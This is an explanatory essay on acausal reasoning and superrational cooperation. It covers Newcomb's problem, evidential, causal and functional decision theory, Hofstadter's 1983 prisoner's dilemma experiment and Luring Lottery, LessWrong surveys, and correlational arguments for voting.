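# Acausal reasoning and superrational cooperation in rationalist community debates

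## How one person's choice can be evidence about another's

Acausal reasoning means basing a choice partly on its links to events it does not cause. The link is usually similarity. When two people think alike and face the same problem, one's decision is some evidence of the other's, even if they have no way to interact. Some people conclude that you should choose as if your decision settled, or at least revealed, what similar agents will choose. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called one form of this view superrationality in 1983, when philosophers had already been debating the underlying puzzle for more than a decade.

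Much of the later argument has taken place in the rationalist community, a loose circle of people around the website LessWrong who write about probability, errors of reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. One of its most influential writers is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, is also a branch of academic philosophy. According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many rationalists take Yudkowsky's decision theory very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

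### Two puzzles

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They cannot talk, they will never play again, and each cares only about her own score. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), so defection is said to dominate cooperation. But both players can reason this way, and if both act on it, each gets 1 point when both could have had 3.

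The physicist William Newcomb devised the other puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A predictor, an agent who acts on a forecast of what you will choose, offers you two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The predictor studied you beforehand and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to one-box. Her predictions are usually right, and she has already left, so the contents are fixed. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) adds a friend who can see into the opaque box from the back but cannot signal to you. Whatever the friend sees, you would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yet one-boxers tend to leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers tend to leave with $1,000.

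The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are arguably the same puzzle. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, recounts how the philosopher David Lewis treated each prisoner as a rough simulation of the other. The other prisoner has the same role as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because you can't influence her choice but your own choice is evidence about it.

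### Three rules for choosing

Three rules dominate the debate. Under each, an agent takes the act with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The rules differ in which probability they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, once you know it is done, gives the best expectation of how things are:

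V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an act, o runs over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the worth of an outcome to you, and P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given the news that you have done a. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects:

V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × u(o)

The expression do(a) stands for an imagined intervention. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) takes the equations that describe how everything in the situation comes about, deletes the one that normally determines your act, puts a in its place, and recomputes. This changes only what lies downstream of the act, so the past and people you cannot reach stay the same.

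Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*, keeps the intervention and moves it to a different place:

V(a) = Σ P(o | do(D = a)) × u(o)

Let D be the output of the decision procedure you are running. Setting D to an action a changes the result everywhere that procedure runs, including in your own body, and everywhere someone has correctly predicted its output.

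Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability q whichever way you choose. A follower of EDT expects q × $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000 from taking both. She therefore takes one box if q exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. With a 90 per cent predictor, the figures are $900,000 and $101,000. A follower of CDT assigns a fixed probability p to the opaque box being full. She expects p × $1,000,000 from taking one box and exactly $1,000 more from taking both, so she takes both however accurate the predictor is. A follower of FDT treats the prediction as depending on her decision. With a 99 per cent predictor, she compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box.

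Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal doubts this, and observes that the usual case for one-boxing, its better average return, applies just as well at 51 per cent. This is awkward for anyone who one-boxes because the predictor seems uncanny, since EDT's arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a follower of CDT again holds fixed the probability p that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3p to her and defecting is worth 1 + 4p, so she defects whatever p is. A follower of FDT who faces someone running the same decision procedure compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. She defects against a player whose choice doesn't depend on that procedure. What a follower of EDT does depends on how strongly the two choices are correlated.

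EDT and FDT give different advice in an older puzzle called the smoking lesion. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of its carriers a fatal cancer, against 1 per cent of everybody else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT refrains, because smoking would be strong evidence that she has the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT both smoke. A predictor's forecast is based on a model of your reasoning, so it would change if you decided differently, but whether you have the lesion would not. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that a smoker who notices her craving already has this evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. But a version of EDT that includes this defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem,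 which removes most of the reason for preferring it to CDT.

FDT grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory (TDT). LessWrong's wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory* gives its slogan as the rule that agents should decide as if they determined the output of the abstract computation they implement. Yudkowsky presented TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, responded with a rival theory in which the agent judges a whole policy, a rule for what she would do in each situation, without first narrowing her view to the situation she is in. The 2017 paper was an attempt to bring both theories under one name, though Dai declined to sign it because he wanted something closer to EDT. Academic philosophy has had a statement of FDT since Levinstein and Soares (2020) published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

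Sjölander notes that there is still no consensus on EDT and CDT. Part of the reason is a disagreement about what a decision rule is for. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical reply, traces the whole FDT programme to the idea that behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent. Defenders of CDT do not accept that test. They think Newcomb's predictor pays people to be irrational, so winning her money doesn't show that taking one box is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she rewards people for the choice itself, however they arrive at it, so anyone can collect the money by predictably taking one box.

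That answer deals with the charge of unfairness, but it does not show that taking one box is right once the boxes are sealed. Both camps want to be one-boxers beforehand. A follower of CDT who hears of the game a day early will gladly precommit, that is, bind herself in advance to take one box, because the binding causes a favourable forecast. (She has no comparable reason to bind herself against smoking.) The camps disagree about what to do at the moment of choice if nothing binds you.

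### How alike is alike enough

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, let q be the probability that the other player's choice matches yours, whichever you choose. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is worth more when 7q > 5, so q must exceed 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

Why 71 per cent here and 50.05 per cent with the boxes? Only the payoffs differ. Write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Cooperation then wins when

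q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 5/7. With Newcomb's payoffs of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, it is 0.5005. In a prisoner's dilemma it is always above one half, but it comes close when the reward for mutual cooperation is much larger than the extra gain from defecting. A weak resemblance between the players therefore supports cooperation only when the stakes are that lopsided.

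The phrase "whichever it is" matters because people can agree often even when their choices are independent. Imagine a population in which nine people in ten cooperate, each for her own reasons. If you cooperate, there is a 90 per cent chance that your partner matches you, which seems well above the threshold. But if you defect, she still cooperates nine times in ten, so you would expect 4.6 from defecting and 2.7 from cooperating. The same caution applies to measures of similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) scores two language models by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about decision theory, and on that test two policies answering at random agree about 34.1 per cent of the time.

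Neal gives a way to work out how much your choice reveals about a stranger's. Suppose that you and the other player come from one population, that an unknown fraction of it cooperates, and that you regard yourself as typical. If you treat every value of that fraction as equally likely, cooperating raises your estimate that the other player cooperates from one half to two thirds, and defecting lowers it to one third. The probability q that the other player chooses as you do is therefore two thirds, just short of the 5/7 needed for EDT to favor cooperating. A follower of EDT defects, expecting 2⅓ points rather than 2. Any knowledge of how people behave weakens the evidence further, since your own choice becomes one more case among many, so at ordinary stakes shared humanity is not enough to make EDT recommend cooperation. With Neal's stakes, a million dollars for joint cooperation and a thousand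 for temptation, your choice remains strong enough evidence to favor cooperating until you have the equivalent of about a thousand earlier cases, equally split between cooperation and defection.

Neal would defect whatever the stakes. He argues that if people are paired at random within one population, cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average than defectors. If there are several groups, some more cooperative than others, and people meet only members of their own group, cooperators may well end up richer, but only because they more often belong to a cooperative group, and nobody joins such a group by cooperating. A follower of EDT can accept all of this. She does not know which group she belongs to, and her choice is evidence about it, so she prefers the choice that suggests she is in a more cooperative group. They disagree about whether you can have a reason to do something because it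 would be good news about a fact you cannot change.

### Software twins, and what they control

Neal's position is hardest to defend when the two agents are exactly alike. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against CDT with a case in which you are a deterministic computer program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Somebody makes an exact copy of you, moves it too far away for any signal to pass between you in time, and feeds you both identical inputs (a room, a whiteboard and some markers). Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand, and each wants money only for itself. A follower of CDT keeps the thousand, because their choice can't affect what the copy does.

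But two of the four results in the payoff table cannot occur. If you write a word on your whiteboard, the same word appears on the copy's, and if you defect, so does the copy. Suppose you begin 99 per cent sure that the copy will defect. Under CDT, you then value cooperation at $10,000, because you see a one per cent chance of receiving a million. If you cooperate, though, you will receive the full million, and you can know this before you choose. It is strange to compare your options using a payoff you have no reason to expect.

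Neal argues that CDT can recommend one-boxing when the predictor is almost perfect. Such accuracy would require a simulation of your thoughts, and you could not tell whether you were the simulation. If you were, taking one box would cause the million to be there. With even odds between the two possibilities, one-boxing gains half of $1,000,000 and loses half of $1,000, an expected net gain of $499,500, so a follower of CDT takes one box. This argument does not extend to the software twins, because it depends on the simulated person wanting the real one to get the money, whereas each twin wants money only for itself. Either twin can add a thousand dollars to its own account by defecting, so being unsure which twin you are changes nothing.

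Carlsmith is willing to say that you can control events you do not cause, including some in the past, and he calls the thought disorienting. The LessWrong post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* draws attention to notes in which Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied to Carlsmith. Soares holds that one algorithm runs in both twins and governs both bodies, and that neither twin controls the other. He compares two people in a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting the stag together but either can settle safely for a hare. Both recognise the game, do the same short calculation and go for the stag, though nobody would say that one had moved the other's arm. If the same two people are asked to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, their drawings will differ, because a drawing depends on far more of the person.

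If Soares is right, you usually share only a small piece of reasoning with a distant agent, and your choices are linked only where that piece settles them. Someone who wavers over Newcomb's problem, swayed by temperament and the last argument she heard, would therefore share her decision process with fewer people elsewhere than someone who applies a fixed rule, because her decision depends on much more about her.

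*Decisions are not about changing the world* offers a third description, without talk of control, in which a choice reveals which possible world the chooser lives in. In the twins case, the chooser lists the possible worlds, finds only two, one where both twins cooperate and one where both defect, and sees that the first has the better outcome.

All three descriptions lead to cooperation between the twins, but *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that the differences between them still matter. FDT is meant to guide people even after they have seen how things turned out, and the post offers three ways to make sense of that: other branches of reality exist, your choice can make your present situation impossible, or you might be an abstract computation rather than a body in a room. Few people accept any of these without argument. Soares, whom the post quotes, concedes that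 calling him "flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection. A follower of EDT can cooperate with her twin without accepting any of the three, because she relies only on a probability. The metaphysics becomes important when the agent already knows the outcome, and the best-known objections to FDT, which concern blackmail, arise in such cases.

### When two procedures are the same

It is unclear which function two people share, and no choice of metaphysics removes this difficulty for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares explain their idea with a case where the shared function is clear, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The machines may differ in design, but if both work, both will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so anyone who reads one display can infer the other.

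Nobody has precisely defined a useful sense of "the same procedure." It has to be looser than identical code, since otherwise a trivial edit would make two procedures different and no two humans would ever share one. It also has to be stricter than giving the same answer to the problem at hand, since all cooperators would then share a procedure by definition, and you could not use that fact until you knew what everyone chose. One candidate is common origin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the case of identical copies to agents that share only some working parts, such as AI systems built on the same base model or organisms with genes in common. But common origin cannot be the whole answer, because Yudkowsky and Soares also want to count two species that arrive at the same decision theory independently.

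Functional decision theory (FDT) takes as given a map of which facts depend on the output of your decision procedure. Its developers call the problem of working out that map from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. The theory also requires you to imagine your procedure returning a different output, which is logically impossible for a given function, and there is no agreed theory of how to reason about such impossibilities. Evidential decision theory (EDT) avoids both problems because it needs only the probability of the other person's choice given yours, but there is little evidence for estimating that probability when almost nobody has faced the choice. In practice, then, a claim that "agents like me" will choose as I do rests on a judgement of similarity that no current theory can check.

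### Five conditions

An appeal to acausal reasoning can fail in several places, and the failures are easier to find if one checks for each one separately. Five conditions matter, and each case requires some of them but not necessarily all.

*Dependence* is the condition that the choices still depend on each other once you account for what you already know. Neal shows that it can fail even with an excellent predictor, using a story from the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger. A predictor called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice tells her nothing new, and she may as well take the thousand. Self-knowledge can have the same effect. If two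 players are alike only in their inclinations, and you can already feel yours, then acting on them adds no evidence about the other player. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that the players may share the process of deliberation itself, and nobody knows the outcome of her own deliberation until it ends. That seems correct, but it makes dependence a demanding condition, because the players must be alike in the reasoning that determines their choices.

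*Recognition* is the condition that the other side can predict or model you. The software twins do not need it, because their choices coincide even if neither knows anything about the other's thoughts. Newcomb's predictor must be able to model you, and so must anyone who proposes a trade or makes a threat, because they act on what they expect you to do. A deal therefore requires recognition as well as a link between the two choices. If the other side cannot tell whether you would keep the bargain, your willingness to keep it does not change how they treat you.

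*Mutual gain* means that both sides do better than they would have without the arrangement. Two prisoners both gain if each gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1. Two identical players dividing a fixed sum cannot both gain, however closely their choices match, because whatever one wins the other loses. Giving in to a threat is not mutual gain either, because although the victim may avoid the worst outcome, she would have been better off if the threatener had never thought of her.

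*Follow-through* is the condition that you keep to the policy even when doing so leaves you worse off. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, you can see the million before you choose. Followers of CDT and EDT now both take the extra $1,000, and a predictor who foresees this will rarely show them a full box. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 because people who would do so are the ones who find the box full. People who had warning can precommit to this choice. For everyone else, follow-through depends on character, and an accurate predictor has no reason to reward someone who would drop the policy under pressure.

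*Concern for distant outcomes* is the condition that you care about results you will never see. The software twins don't need it, because the twin that chooses receives the million itself. Suppose your cooperation is correlated with a benefit to strangers in another galaxy that you will never observe. The choices might be as closely linked as the twins' choices, but someone who cares only about what affects her own life would still have no reason to cooperate.

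## Hofstadter's 1983 experiment with twenty friends

Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" in 1983 to explain what he thought his friends had got wrong in a game for real money. He was writing a monthly column for *Scientific American*, which agreed to pay the winnings. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints the columns with postscripts in which he sounds less sure of himself.

### The letter and the replies

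Hofstadter sent the same letter by special delivery to twenty friends, inviting each to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against the other nineteen. Each had to choose either C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that choice would count in all nineteen pairings. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, in dollars. If everyone chose C, each would get $57, and if everyone chose D, each would get $19. A single defector among nineteen cooperators would get $95 and leave the rest with $54 apiece. A player who faces k cooperators earns 3k dollars with C and 19 + 4k with D, so D always pays at least $19 more.

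Hofstadter asked the players to get as much money as they could for themselves, whether or not anyone else got more. They had to telephone their answers on the day the letter came, without consulting anyone, and give a short reason. He told them they were all very bright, and about equally so. He explicitly said to decide by reasoning alone only in a paragraph he wrote for the column's readers and wished he had put in the letter. He asked players there to disregard morality and guilt, to reason about one another's reasoning, and to remember that everyone has the same instructions.

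Hofstadter had expected most players to cooperate, but fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have got $57. However, a defector who switched alone would have got only $18.

Several defectors relied on dominance. David Policansky compared the choice to two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep wanting to cooperate, but couldn't justify it because nothing he did would affect the others. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist known for showing how well cooperative strategies do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner got confused trying to guess what others would guess, compared the problem to Newcomb's paradox, and defected with regret.

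The cooperators' reasoning was no closer to what Hofstadter had in mind. Chris Morgan flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the dupe who buys the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sells it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter complained that such people had chosen C for the wrong reasons, so the six C's do not show that six people accepted superrationality.

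Scott Buresh used his own leanings to predict the other players' choices, but still defected. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted six or seven cooperators. He calculated that defecting would then pay about three times as much as cooperating. His forecast was right. Hofstadter had made a similar one himself, projecting a final score of 14–6 after seven calls had gone 5–2 for defection. So these players did resemble one another, and one person's leanings were informative about the group. But Buresh's calculation would have favoured defection however many cooperators he predicted, because he treated his own choice as separate from the forecast.

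### The argument from long division

Hofstadter thought the players were linked much more tightly than a pollster's sample. His argument runs as follows:

1. All the players face the same situation.
2. Each decides by reasoning alone.
3. A valid argument compels everyone who follows it, so if reasoning yields an answer, it yields the same answer for all.
4. Therefore either everyone chooses C or everyone chooses D.
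5. Each player would rather have $57 than $19.
6. Therefore the answer is C.

Hofstadter compares the players to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who are both dividing 507 by 13. Both will get 39, and nobody supposes that one child has influenced the other. If the girl first writes 49 and then corrects it, she changes her belief about what the boy has written, but not his paper. For the same reason, Hofstadter says, you should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on your desk. He admits that "choose" is a misleading word for this, because children work out the answer to a division rather than choosing it.

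He also tells a story in which you and your friend Jane have identical taste in music. You want to hear concert A, and you wish Jane would go to concert B and tell you about it. The more alike your tastes are, the more useful her report would be and the less likely she is to go. A player who hopes to be the only defector has the same problem, since whatever leads her to defect will lead the others to defect too. This is a good reply to anyone who defects in the hope of $95. But Policansky and Nagel didn't need that hope to justify defecting, because defecting also pays more when everyone else defects.

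In *Superrationality* (2006), Hal Finney found a weakness in the final step of Hofstadter's argument. Finney, a cryptographer, was writing on the Extropy mailing list, where futurists discussed many of these ideas before LessWrong existed. He accepted that two rational players will do the same thing. But rational players rule out any option that is worse whatever the others do, which excludes C, so they both defect. The long division analogy has the same weakness. The schoolgirl gets 39 without considering which answer it would be nice for everyone to have, whereas Hofstadter's players arrive at C by comparing two worlds and picking the one they prefer.

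Finney and Hofstadter each assume what the other disputes. Finney rules out C by comparing C and D while holding the other answers fixed, and Hofstadter denies that a player may do this when the others are reasoning just as she is. Hofstadter half conceded this in a postscript, where he wondered whether the question might be undecidable, so that one could add the rationality of cooperation as a new axiom, like the parallel postulate in geometry. He guessed that civilisations that adopted the axiom would outlast those that didn't. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his own clone, although he wavered about his mirror image.

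Finney put more weight on Hofstadter's failure to persuade his own friends and on the fact that no economists were using the idea after twenty years. Unpopularity is usually weak evidence against an argument, but this argument assumes that the players will all reason their way to the same answer. If reason dictates one answer and all twenty players followed reason, they could not have split 14–6. Hofstadter can say that the fourteen reasoned badly, but then a player who reasons well cannot count on the others to match her, which was her reason for choosing C.

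Hofstadter saw that rationality alone was not enough for cooperation. Each player must also depend on the others to be rational, on their depending on everyone else to be rational, and so on. He calls a group of reasoners in this relationship superrational. The definition is recursive, since a superrational thinker takes into account that everyone else in the group is superrational too. Members of such a group will cooperate, but the definition gives a player no way to tell whether she is in one. Hofstadter's friends had only a letter from him, and his word that the others were bright. One way around this problem is to let the players inspect each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) study a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between computer programs that can read one another's source code, so that each program's decision to cooperate can depend on the other's code.

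The premise that reason dictates a single answer can fail even for ideal reasoners. In *Superrational types* (2018), Tohmé and Viglizzo define superrational play only for symmetric games. In those games, everyone gets the same payoff when everyone acts alike, so at least one common action is best for all, but several may tie. Two drivers who meet on an unmarked road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, and they cannot work out which side to choose by shared logic alone. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out that such ties contradict the premise of Hofstadter's reasoning.

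Some people do seem to reason as Hofstadter hoped, without any theory. *Interlude for Behavioral Economics*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which 37 per cent of players cooperated when they knew nothing about their partner's move. Cooperation fell to 3 per cent when players learned that their partner had defected, and to 16 per cent when they learned that their partner had cooperated. If players had cooperated out of fairness, they should have cooperated most with a known cooperator. The post suggests a "folk version" of superrationality, in which people feel that their own choice settles the other's until they learn what it was. Another possibility is that people don't think through either case properly until they know which one they are in.

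### When the best common choice is a gamble

A superrational player can also choose C with some probability p, assuming that everyone else will settle on the same p. In a two-person game with the letter's payoffs, each player then expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars. This amount rises as p increases to 1, so certain cooperation is best. If all twenty friends had flipped a coin, as Morgan did, they would have averaged $42.75, almost exactly what the actual defectors got. Randomising beats certain cooperation only when a defector and a cooperator together collect more than two cooperators do, but here they collect $5, compared with $6 for two cooperators.

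Hofstadter invented the Platonia dilemma as a case where randomising is essential. An eccentric trillionaire writes to twenty people who cannot contact each other. Any of them may send a telegram with her name on it. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender gets a billion dollars, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If everyone sends, all lose, and if nobody sends, all lose. So each player should roll a die and send with probability p. With N players, the chance of exactly one telegram is

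N × p × (1 − p)^(N − 1)

which is highest at p = 1/N. For twenty players this gives a 37.7 per cent chance that somebody wins, falling towards 1/e, or about 36.8 per cent, as the number of players grows. Each player has just under a 2 per cent chance of the billion.

In the Platonia dilemma, a player whose die comes up wrong may be tempted to send the telegram anyway. If the other nineteen are all keeping to their dice, there is a 37.7 per cent chance that none of them has sent one, so staying silent means giving up a better than one-in-three chance of a billion dollars. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. For people with weak wills, he imagines a button that rolls the die and acts on the result irrevocably. The original letter didn't require players to keep to a plan in this way, because they had nothing left to resist once they had telephoned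 their answers. In the Platonia dilemma, nearly everyone has to hold back after seeing the die go against them, and if the temptation is a good enough reason for one of them to send, it is good enough for all of them.

### Reverberant doubt

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, defended defection and devised a game to show why. Twenty people from your high-school class sit in separate cubicles, each facing a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that you should refrain. Wolf said he would push, even if he knew the other players were all logicians.

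Nobody in Wolf's dilemma can gain by exploiting the others, so the only reason to push is fear that someone else will. Hofstadter describes how that fear might grow: you suspect that one person in twenty may waver, which makes you waver slightly. But if you are wavering, everyone else probably is too, so the risk is much greater than you first thought, and you waver more. The belief that the others think as you do, which was supposed to support cooperation, now adds to your doubt. Hofstadter calls this process reverberant doubt and notes that clever people may fall into it faster than slow ones.

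The slide is less inevitable than he suggests. Refraining has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above one in ten. If their choices are independent, each of them needs to be only about 89 per cent likely to refrain. With a 1 per cent doubt about each person, refraining is still worth about $826 on average, so a doubt that small is a reason to push only if thinking about it makes it more than ten times larger. Harsher stakes leave less room for doubt. In one of Hofstadter's variants, pushing gives you an even chance of survival, everyone lives if nobody pushes, and a single push kills all who refrained. Each of the others would then have to be more than 96 per cent likely to refrain.

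### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter ended the June 1983 column with a real contest, the Luring Lottery, open to anyone. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and people could claim as many entries as they liked on a single postcard. Claiming more entries improved a person's chance of winning but shrank the prize. Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully. Under the superrational plan, each of them would roll a die with about 6,667 faces and send one entry only if a chosen face came up. That would have produced one or two entries on average, and an expected prize of nearly $520,000.

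Hofstadter received more than 2,000 postcards, of which 1,133 claimed a single entry, 33 claimed a million and 14 claimed a googolplex (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Some readers filled their cards with factorial signs or used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that he couldn't tell which was the largest. The prize was effectively zero. Many of those who asked for one entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, which he dismissed as "hogwash". The 1,133 single entries alone would have reduced the prize to about $883. He thought the real cooperators were the readers who had rolled a die and did not enter.

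Finney was one of them. He estimated that there were about 100,000 players, made up a five-digit number, opened a book of random digits with his eyes closed and put his finger on the page. The digits did not match, so he sent nothing. (By 2006 he misremembered the contest as a prize for the largest number.) This method is difficult in practice because even players who reason identically have to agree on how many of them there are. If Hofstadter was right about the 10,000 careful readers and all of them had used Finney's odds, there would have been a 90 per cent chance that nobody entered.

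Hofstadter had expected the greed and had been sure that the magazine's money was safe, but the result still disturbed him. He concluded that people in a large crowd wrongly think their ideas are unique, since nearly everyone who wrote down an enormous number seemed to expect to be the only one. That seems a fair reading of the postcards. He also concluded that anyone who knows she is typical of a group must act as if many others will do the same as her. This goes further than the evidence. Too few readers showed Finney's restraint to save the prize, and a reader who could foresee the flood of postcards, as Hofstadter did, had no reason to think that enough others would show restraint if she did.

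### How LessWrong readers received it

The essays were hard to find online until the pseudonymous writer gwern (2012) announced a transcription in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*. gwern called them possibly the main inspiration for Yudkowsky's views on game theory. Commenters on LessWrong were mostly enthusiastic. Alex Flint called the first essay the best introduction he had read to the kind of reasoning behind timeless decision theory. Another reader accepted the argument for clones and ideal reasoners but not for real people, and cited Hofstadter's own results as proof.

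A commenter called orthonormal replaced Hofstadter's all-or-nothing premise with something more usable. Some players reason about their own similarity to others, and the rest decide on other grounds. If you belong to the reflective group, you are in effect choosing for that group alone. Suppose it has m members, including you, and c other players would cooperate regardless. In Hofstadter's game each member gets 3(m − 1 + c) dollars if the group cooperates and 19 + 4c if it defects. Cooperation therefore pays when

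3(m − 1) > 19 + c

Cooperating is better for the group only if it includes at least eight of the twenty players when nobody else would cooperate, or at least ten when six others would. Orthonormal would have defected in 1983 because none of Hofstadter's friends seemed to think this way, but might cooperate among LessWrong veterans.

Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory, advised the opposite. He argued that a player in 1983 had no data about how people behave in such games, so her own decision was strong evidence about everyone else's. A player today would know of surveys and experiments, so her decision would be weaker evidence. He is right that such data weakens the evidence, but on Neal's assumptions that evidence was never strong enough to favour cooperating at these payoffs, even for a player with no data.

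LessWrong's annual surveys offer a rough test of whether its readers cooperate with each other. The *2013 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2013), run by the blogger Scott Alexander, ended with a raffle for $60 multiplied by the fraction of players who cooperated. Cooperators got one ticket each and defectors got four. Of 1,389 people who answered, 995 (71.6 per cent) cooperated and 394 defected. More than a quarter therefore defected in an audience friendly to Hofstadter's argument, where 1,036 people said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem and only 119 said they would take both. A defector's four tickets were worth about 6.7 cents, against 1.7 cents for a cooperator's one. If everybody had cooperated, each person's ticket would have been worth 4.3 cents.

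Because so little was at stake, the result is weak evidence of how many cooperators were superrational. In the comments, one respondent reported cooperating in the hope of acausally leading others to do the same, and another had already resolved to cooperate with anyone who seemed rational. Others cooperated on principle because the prize was trivial, or because it felt right even though defecting looked like the logical choice. Some defectors preferred that the money stay with whoever was paying. In answer to a hypothetical question in the first survey, in 2009, almost the same share of respondents (72.2 per cent of 133) said they would cooperate with another LessWrong user, but only 42 per cent said they would cooperate with a robot that cared only about paper clips. Hofstadter's argument could explain the drop if respondents thought the robot reasoned less like them, but so could ordinary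 dislike of the robot.

In 2013, respondents who cooperated were also more likely to expect cooperation from others, as one would expect if they were generalising from their own choice. Respondents were not very good at estimating the rate of cooperation. Alexander asked for a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the true rate, and only 346 of the 647 usable answers contained it.

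## Voting and keeping one's word

Hofstadter's games were artificial, but many people have used a version of his argument by asking a friend who can't be bothered to vote what would happen if everyone stayed at home. Some writers apply the same reasoning to keeping promises and secrets. These uses are modest because they require only an hour at a polling station or a little self-restraint, and most people already approve of both.

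### From one vote to a thousand

The usual case against voting is that one vote almost never decides an election. The chance that it will depends on what you know about the race. If 100 million other voters each tossed a fair coin, they would tie about once in 12,500 elections. If each had a 50.1 per cent chance of choosing one particular side, they would practically never tie. Real voters don't know which way the electorate leans or how far, so it makes more sense to start from their uncertainty about the margin. Suppose the margin among everyone else is equally likely to be anything from 5 million votes one way to 5 million the other. One more vote then has a one in ten million chance of changing the result. The LessWrong post *Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity* uses a more cautious figure for the United States, at least one in 100 million.

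Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, or $30 billion in all, and one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. A selfish voter expects to gain a thousandth of a cent by voting, while a voter who counts everyone's gain as her own expects $3,000. If voting takes $20 worth of her time, the second voter should vote, and causal decision theory (CDT) is enough to explain why. The philosopher Zach Barnett defends this kind of argument, in which high stakes can, at least sometimes, make up for the tiny chance of changing the outcome.

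The correlational case adds that your voting is evidence that like-minded people vote too. Sylvester Kollin, who writes on decision theory, observes that your correlation with any one person is very low, but that the total effect could be substantial in a large population. If your party has 50 million supporters and your voting is evidence that each is 0.002 percentage points more likely to vote, that amounts to 1,000 extra votes. A thousand votes have a one in 10,000 chance of changing the result, so the expected value of your voting rises from $3,000 to $3 million.

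According to *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, an article on the Alignment Forum, you are in effect deciding whether a whole cohort of similar people votes, and should weigh the cohort's costs against what its votes achieve. If 1,000 people each spend $20 worth of time, the comparison is $3 million in benefits against $20,000 in costs, the same ratio as $3,000 against $20 for one voter. The correlation between voters therefore makes no difference to someone who counts everybody's money and time equally. It doesn't make voting worthwhile for a selfish voter either, whose expected gain rises only to one cent.

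The correlation matters to people who are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic. Suppose a voter cares a little about strangers and counts only the hour she loses by voting, not the hours other voters lose. On causal grounds, she should vote if she values a stranger's dollar at least 1/150 as much as her own. With 1,000 correlated votes, the threshold falls to 1/150,000.

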